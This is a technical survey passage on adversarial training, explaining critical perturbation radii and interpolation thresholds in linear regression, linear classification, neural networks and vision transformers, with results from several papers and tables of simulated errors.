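Hassani and Javanmard (2022) studied models that are nonlinear in the input in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*. Each of N features applies a fixed random projection to a d-dimensional Gaussian input, sets negative values to zero, and shifts the result by a constant. Training adjusts only the coefficients on these features. The adversary can move the original input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε in both training and testing. In this setup, N can vary without changing the prediction problem.

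They derived the error under attack in the limit where the number of features N, the number of samples n and the input dimension d grow in proportion. With almost no attack, the error peaked at N = n and then fell, as in ordinary double descent. With three samples per input dimension, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, the error was lowest at a finite N above n and rose as more features were added. At ε of 1 or more, the trained model did worse than the zero model at every N they considered. In their simulations d is 100, so ε = 1 is 10% of the length of a typical input. Under a weak attack (ε = 0.1), with 100 or 1,000 samples per dimension, the error rose with N over the whole range in one of their settings, including where N < n.

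These results are evidence against large adversarially trained models, but less direct evidence against the minimum-norm interpolator. Hassani and Javanmard show that, in the limit, the attack adds ε times a norm of the coefficients to the absolute residual of every sample. The resulting loss is that of linear adversarial training with a different norm, so it should also have an interpolation threshold once N exceeds n. If that threshold shrinks like 1/√(ln n), as it does for independent linear features, any fixed ε lies above it in the limit, and the models on Hassani and Javanmard's curves would have positive training error.

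### When the adversary can reach the training inputs

A much more general negative result appeared in January 2026 in Peng and Yang's *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They derive the smallest worst-case error that any interpolating method can guarantee when an adversary moves new inputs by up to r. The inputs are spread over a d-dimensional cube, and the labels come from an unknown smooth function plus noise. The method may return any function whose training residuals are all at most t.

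If the method may leave residuals of any size, the best possible squared error is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} ,$$

where s measures the smoothness of the function. Limiting the residuals to t adds one more term. For a new input x, it is the expected value of

$$\max_i\ \bigl(|\text{noise}_i|-t\bigr)_+^2$$

over the training inputs within distance r of x, where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The reason is simple. A model that nearly reproduces a noisy label is wrong at that training input by almost the full noise, and the adversary can move a nearby new input onto it.

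The damage depends on t and on the number of training inputs within reach, which is of order $nr^d$:

| Largest residual allowed, t | Effect on the error under attack |
|---|---|
| At least a constant times √(log n) | None on the rate |
| Between a constant and a smaller power of log n | Falls more slowly than any power of n, once $nr^d$ is of order 1 |
| At most a constant times the noise level, including exact fits | Extra error of order $nr^d$ while this is small; no convergence once it is of order 1; growth like log($nr^d$) once it is well above log n |

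In the last case, the interpolating method eventually does worse than predicting zero everywhere. Without an attack, exact fitting need not worsen the rate, because the fit can follow a good smooth estimate except in a narrow spike at each training input, which ordinary test points almost never hit.

The table shows the contrast in median squared errors from Peng and Yang's simulations, which used the function x³ − x on the interval from −2 to 2, with 80 samples and noise of variance 0.5.

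| Method | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial fit, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial fit that matches every label | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Minimum-norm neural network that matches every label | 0.823 | 2.639 |

More data made the exact fits worse. For another function, with r = 0.1, increasing the sample size from 80 to 300 lowered the error of the ordinary local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the error of the version that fits the data exactly from 1.233 to 2.246. A typical new input has about 4 training inputs within reach when there are 80 samples and about 15 when there are 300. The largest squared noise value averages about 1.2 among 4 draws and 2.2 among 15, so the noise alone accounts for errors of this size.

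Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the training error fell, but the ordinary test error rose from 0.595 to 0.681. The test error under an attack of radius 0.1, with inputs scaled to the range from 0 to 1, rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The increase was less pronounced when the network used all the predictors, which fits the theory, since training inputs lie further apart in higher dimensions.

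The spikes don't occur in minimum-norm linear regression. Peng and Yang's theory fixes the dimension while the number of samples grows, so many training inputs come within the adversary's reach. With 60 samples and 2,000 independent Gaussian features, by contrast, training inputs are typically 63 apart, while an attack at the threshold has length 2. A linear function also can't form a spike. It has to spread the label noise over its coefficients, and their norm measures the harm.

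That harm can be large even when the ordinary error is very low. Hao and Zhang showed in 2024, according to Peng and Yang, that the error of the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator under attack can diverge in cases where overfitting is benign. Suppose a few strong features carry the signal, and another 10,000 features with standard deviation 0.01 absorb the noise in 100 labels. If the noise has variance 1, fitting it adds only about 0.01 to the ordinary squared error. But the coefficients that fit it have length 10, so an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1 can shift a prediction by 1. The threshold in this case is only about 0.03, which correctly indicates that the interpolator is vulnerable.

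### Choosing a radius

The first step is to compute δ̄ in the norm of the expected attack. If the attack is smaller than δ̄, training at the attack's radius will return the minimum-norm interpolator. That interpolator may not be robust enough, and any improvement has to come from a larger training radius or another method.

In the example with 60 samples and 200 independent features, the best training radius can be far from the test radius. Suppose the true coefficients have length 1, the noise has variance 1, and the attack radius is 1% of the input length, or 0.14. The expected squared error under attack is then about 2.4 at every training radius up to δ̄, including 0.14 itself. It is 2.0 above the zero-solution radius, which is more than 15 times the test radius. Ridge regression tuned for ordinary prediction reaches 1.98. Ribeiro and colleagues also found in their experiments that the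 best training radius was not always the test radius.

A search over radii therefore needs only one candidate at or below δ̄, with the rest between δ̄ and the zero-solution radius δ₀. The default radii designed for clean prediction are reasonable candidates, but they do not depend on the strength of the attack.

Validation should use the error under attack. For a linear model, this error can be computed without simulating an adversary, by adding δ_test‖β‖\* to the absolute residual of each held-out sample before squaring. Ordinary validation uses only the residual, so it gives the same score to two models that predict equally well, even if one has ten times the norm of the other.

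In cross-validation, each fold trains on fewer samples than the final fit and so has a different threshold. In the example with 200 features and noise labels, the estimate of δ̄ is 0.45 for all 60 samples but 0.56 for the 48 used to train each fold in five-fold cross-validation. With a radius of 0.5, the model would typically interpolate in every fold but not in the final fit, so the validation scores would measure a different kind of model from the one the user ends up with. Users can detect this mismatch by comparing the chosen radius with δ̄ in each fold and in the full sample.

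## Critical perturbation sizes in classification and neural networks

Linear classification also has a critical radius, at and above which no linear model can classify every training sample correctly under attack. This differs from the regression threshold δ̄, above which exact fits still exist but are no longer optimal. Most of the evidence from neural networks concerns the kind of limit seen in classification.

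### The margin threshold

Let every label be 1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of $x_i^\top\beta$. The prediction is correct when the margin $y_ix_i^\top\beta$ is positive. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a margin z, falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. An adversary can lower each margin by exactly δ‖β‖\*, so the adversarial loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Bigl(1+e^{-(y_ix_i^\top\beta-\delta\|\beta\|_*)}\Bigr).$$

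This loss has no absolute residual, so it has no corner at an exact fit, and its only corners come from the norm. In their 2024 work on solvers, Ribeiro and colleagues remove these corners by replacing the norm with a separate variable that must be at least as large as the norm. Gradient descent on the resulting smooth problem has a guaranteed error of order 1/k after k steps, compared with 1/√k for the usual method.

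Whether the loss can approach zero depends on the largest margin that a model of norm 1 can give to all the samples at once:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\beta\|_*\le1}\ \min_i\ y_ix_i^\top\beta .$$

Geometrically, γ is the distance from the best decision boundary to the nearest training input, measured in the attack's norm. Adversarial training can drive the loss to zero exactly when δ < γ. If δ is less than γ, the best β keeps every margin at γ − δ or more under attack. Scaling up β scales up these margins, so the loss tends to zero. If δ is at least γ, every β leaves some sample with a margin of zero or less under attack. That sample's loss is at least log 2, so the average loss is at least (log 2)/n.

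Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove a matching result for the exponential loss e⁻ᶻ. Below γ the loss approaches zero without any finite β attaining it, and above γ a finite β attains the minimum. With this loss the attack term factors out, and the logarithm of the adversarial loss is

$$\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-y_ix_i^\top\beta}\Bigr)+\delta\|\beta\|_* .$$

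Once the coefficients are large, increasing their norm by one unit lowers the first term by at most about γ and raises the second by δ, so further growth reduces the sum only when δ < γ.

For example, take the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are a distance 2 apart, with labels 1 and −1. The best boundary lies halfway between them, so γ = 1 for ℓ2 attacks. A classifier with coefficients (b, 0) and positive b has a margin of (1 − δ)b on both samples under attack, which gives these losses:

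| Radius δ | b = 1 | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.0067 | below 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 10.0 |

Above radius 1, the best classifier is b = 0, with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

The solution to squared-error regression on the same two samples also changes at radius 1, from the exact fit b = 1 to b = 0, but below that radius the attack still causes a squared error of δ². The classification loss can go to zero because classification requires only the correct sign and the coefficients can grow without limit.

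The regression threshold δ̄ and the classification threshold γ usually differ. When all labels are 1 or −1, the minimum-norm interpolator β̂ has a margin of 1 on every sample, so γ is at least 1/‖β̂‖\*. The regression threshold is at most the mean absolute label divided by ‖β̂‖\*, which is also 1/‖β̂‖\*, so δ̄ ≤ γ. For the nearly parallel inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) with opposite labels, both ℓ2 thresholds are about 0.034. If both labels are 1, δ̄ is 0.045 but γ rises to 1.41, because classification does not require correcting a prediction of 1.05 to 1.

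For large perturbations, classification has the same threshold as regression. Comparing zero with small β again shows that β = 0 is optimal for the logistic loss when the radius is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁.

Margins on real tabular data can be very small. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured them on 13 datasets. For six of these, more than 10% of the examples had to be removed before a linear classifier could separate the classes. Once enough examples had been removed to make the classes linearly separable, nine of the 13 datasets had a margin of at least 0.001.

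### Which separator gradient descent selects

Below γ, many directions of β drive the loss to zero, so the training algorithm determines the classifier. Li and colleagues prove that, for ℓ2 attacks of any radius below γ, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. Training without an adversary converges to the same direction, so the attack does not change the solution, as in regression below δ̄.

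It can, however, make training much faster. Li and colleagues prove that if the radius is suitably close to γ, the direction comes within a distance ε of its limit in a number of steps bounded by a quantity that grows like 1/ε². The corresponding bound for ordinary training grows like e^(1/ε). For ε = 0.1 these factors are 100 and about 22,000, before constants that depend on the data. But the user has to know γ in advance to choose such a radius.

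Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent favours the direction with the largest Euclidean margin after the worst attack, and this direction can change with the radius. For one sample with features (1, 2) and label 1, γ = 2 and the direction without an attack is (1, 2). At radius 0.5 it is (1, 3), and from radius 1 up to 2 it is (0, 1), so the classifier gradually stops using the first feature. Regression returns the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator, which ignores the first feature at every positive radius below 2. A tiny ℓ∞ radius therefore barely changes this classifier but can change a regression model substantially.

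### A sharp transition in high dimensions

For random data, the critical radius is almost deterministic when the problem is large. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, study two classes centred at μ and −μ, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every feature. They call a training set robustly separable if some linear classifier classifies every sample correctly under attack, that is, if δ < γ.

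They let the number of samples n and the number of features p grow in a fixed ratio. Below a critical value of n/p, the probability that the data are robustly separable tends to one, and above it this probability tends to zero. For ℓ2 attacks, their formula for the critical ratio can be rewritten as

$$\max_{0\le t<1}\ \frac{1-t^2}{\mathbb E\bigl[(g+\delta-t\|\mu\|_2)_+^2\bigr]} ,$$

where g is a standard Gaussian number, the subscript + replaces negative values by zero, and t is the cosine of the angle between β and μ. Aligning β with μ helps on every sample, but it leaves less freedom to fit the noise in individual samples.

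Evaluating the formula for ‖μ‖₂ = 1 gives the table below. Its last column is the highest accuracy any linear classifier of this form can have on new data under the same attack.

| Radius δ | Critical samples per feature | Samples for 400 features | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1,480 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 600 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 290 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 95 | 16% |

At radius 2, the adversary can move the centre of one class onto the centre of the other. Yet with 400 features and fewer than about 95 samples, a linear classifier can typically still fit the whole training set under attack by using the noise in each sample, which doesn't help it classify new data.

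Below the threshold, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that ℓ2 adversarial training leaves accuracy on new, unperturbed data unchanged, as expected if gradient descent finds the same separator at every radius. With ℓ∞ attacks, this accuracy falls as the radius grows. Above the threshold, it rises with the radius for ℓ2 attacks, and first rises and then falls for ℓ∞ attacks. The rise for ℓ2 attacks probably occurs because a larger radius turns β towards the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels, which estimates μ well in this model. Simulations with 400 features, averaged over 100 runs, closely matched Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's predictions.

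### What limits a neural network

Nobody appears to have proved or measured a transition like the one at δ̄ in a neural network trained with squared loss. The proof for linear models relies on the attack increasing the absolute error on every sample by the same amount, δ‖β‖\*. A network can be nearly flat around each training input and change steeply in between, so its errors need not increase in this way.

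A model with unlimited flexibility can classify every attacked training input correctly if the perturbation size is less than half the distance between the closest training inputs with different labels. One way is to give each input the label of its nearest training sample. With larger perturbations, the adversary can move two differently labelled inputs to the same point, and any classifier must get one of them wrong.

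Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances on four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm. Their usual attack radii are well below half the separation:

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half the distance / radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
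| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The last two rows exclude a few images, such as one in SVHN that appears twice with different labels and would make the smallest distance zero. Yang and colleagues also prove that if whole classes, and not only the training images, are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under attacks of radius r. They conclude that the known trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from the training methods and is not inherent in the data.

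Separation between classes does not make the right classifier easy to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a sample can be closer to a sample of another class than to samples of its own class, even when the classes are too far apart for the attack to make them overlap. A nearest-neighbour classifier then fits the training data under attack but misclassifies new images.

A real network also has a limited number of parameters. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how many parameters a ReLU network, which sets negative values to zero between layers, needs to fit any N labelled inputs in d dimensions under ℓ2 attack. The number depends on ρ, the attack radius divided by half the class separation. If ρ is 1 or more, no continuous function can fit the data under attack. If ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic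 factors, the same as without an attack.

That bound covers only tiny attacks. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, 1/(5N√d) is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. For ρ above about 0.004, the number of parameters that Kim and colleagues show to be sufficient grows like ρ⁴, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 16. They also construct a dataset on which the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² min(N − 1, d) units, which is 768 at ρ = 0.5 and the dimensions of CIFAR-10. These are worst-case results, so smaller networks may be enough for real images.

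### Fitting random labels under attack

Random labels are a severe test of how much a network can fit. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a large convolutional network on them under ℓ∞ attack. They compared two methods. Plain adversarial training finds the attacked images by taking repeated gradient steps. TRADES minimises the loss on unperturbed images plus a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack. With the true labels and radius 8/255, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. With random labels they differed sharply:

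| Radius | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | fits | not reported |
| 2/255 | does not converge | not reported |
| 8/255 | does not converge | fits 99.6% under attack |
| 16/255 | does not converge | fits nearly 100% |
| 32/255 | does not fit | does not fit |

Plain adversarial training appears to have a critical radius between 1/255 and 2/255, but neither the data nor the size of the network causes it. TRADES fitted random labels with the same network at a radius eight times larger than 2/255. Plain training improved when it started with the loss on unperturbed images and gradually replaced it with the adversarial loss. Larger networks and other optimisers did not help.

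Dong and colleagues explain the failure to converge by unstable gradients. As the weights change, the worst perturbation of an image can jump, which makes the gradient jump too. Their bound on the size of this jump grows in proportion to the perturbation radius. In linear regression, however, the adversarial loss is convex, so a failure to converge cannot be mistaken for a property of the optimum.

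At 32/255, neither method came close to a complete fit even with the true labels. Dong and colleagues again attribute this to unstable gradients, but the distances measured by Yang and colleagues suggest another contributing cause. Half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes is 0.106, or 27/255, so no classifier can achieve a perfect fit at 32/255. How much this matters depends on how many pairs of images from different classes are that close, which can't be determined from the smallest distance alone.

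The high accuracies under attack may be too high, because an attack of ten gradient steps can miss the worst perturbation. Ordinary regularisation also matters more than Dong and colleagues suggest when they describe its effect on memorisation as not significant. With random crops, flips and weight decay, TRADES fitted only 69.6% of the random labels under attack, down from 99.6%, though it still fitted 99.3% of the unperturbed images. Because accuracy on unperturbed data can stay close to 100% while the fit under attack deteriorates, an experiment that records only one of the two could misestimate the critical radius.

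### Vision transformers

The most recent theory with explicit limits on the radius concerns vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and weight each patch using an attention mechanism. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified two-layer version. In the data, one patch carries a signal of length ‖μ‖ in one of two perpendicular directions, depending on the class, and the other patches are noise. An ℓ2 adversary can move every patch by up to τ.

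They prove that training drives the adversarial loss close to zero in two ranges of τ, provided that there are enough samples and the signal is strong enough:

- When τ is at most of order ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, the network learns to attend to the signal patch.
- When τ is larger but still at most a constant times ‖μ‖, attention stays almost uniform and the network behaves like a linear model.

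They also prove that when τ ≥ ‖μ‖, every classifier has an error of at least 25% on attacked new data. No classifier can beat chance already once τ reaches about 0.71‖μ‖. The two signals are √2‖μ‖ apart, so when τ is half that distance, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, leaving only noise unrelated to the class.

In a simulation with 25 training samples and two patches, Zhang and colleagues found that the adversarial training loss went to zero at perturbation sizes τ = 0.02‖μ‖ and 0.1‖μ‖ but not at 0.5‖μ‖. They link the failure at 0.5‖μ‖ to their impossibility theorem, but that theorem applies only when τ is at least ‖μ‖.

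The linear margin threshold is a better explanation. With uniform attention, the network classifies the average of the two patches. Averaging halves the signal, so the two class centres are 0.71‖μ‖ apart, but the adversary can still move the average by τ. The noise in this simulation is too weak to add much to the margin, so the largest margin is about half that distance, 0.35‖μ‖. This is between the radius at which training succeeded (0.1‖μ‖) and the radius at which it failed.

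A network that attended only to the signal patch might tolerate attacks of up to 0.71‖μ‖, if the adversary could not redirect the network's attention. The failure at 0.5‖μ‖ may therefore reflect how the network learns rather than what it can represent, as with plain adversarial training on random labels. The three radii tested are too few to locate a transition. Zhang and colleagues also tested larger transformers on real images and saw sharp changes in test accuracy, but they kept the radius fixed and varied the number of samples and the signal strength.

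### Robust and catastrophic overfitting

Two well-known effects in neural networks sound similar to the interpolation threshold, but both happen over the course of training at a fixed radius.

Robust overfitting is a gradual decline in accuracy on attacked test data while the fit to attacked training data keeps improving. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the network memorising fully confident labels for ambiguous images. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs with true labels, a network trained with TRADES ended with 99.7% accuracy on attacked training images and 37.5% on attacked test images. Stopping training early is a common remedy. Peng and Yang suggest that robust regression may also require stopping well before the ordinary test error reaches its minimum.

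Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse in robustness that mainly affects training with a single-step gradient attack. In a run reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, or pass through the data. The network still resisted the single-step attack, so the collapse did not show in the training loss. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this collapse with the gradual decline of robust overfitting.

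*SORA* (2026) reviews remedies such as random starting points for the attack and step sizes that adapt during training. A single-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) avoided the collapse in all of the paper's tests at radius 8/255 and used about 2% more computation than the basic single-step method.

Catastrophic overfitting occurs when the attack used in training no longer finds the worst-case perturbations. It cannot occur in a linear model, because a single gradient step in the right norm already gives the worst perturbation. It differs from the abrupt change at δ̄, which comes from the exact solution of the training problem.
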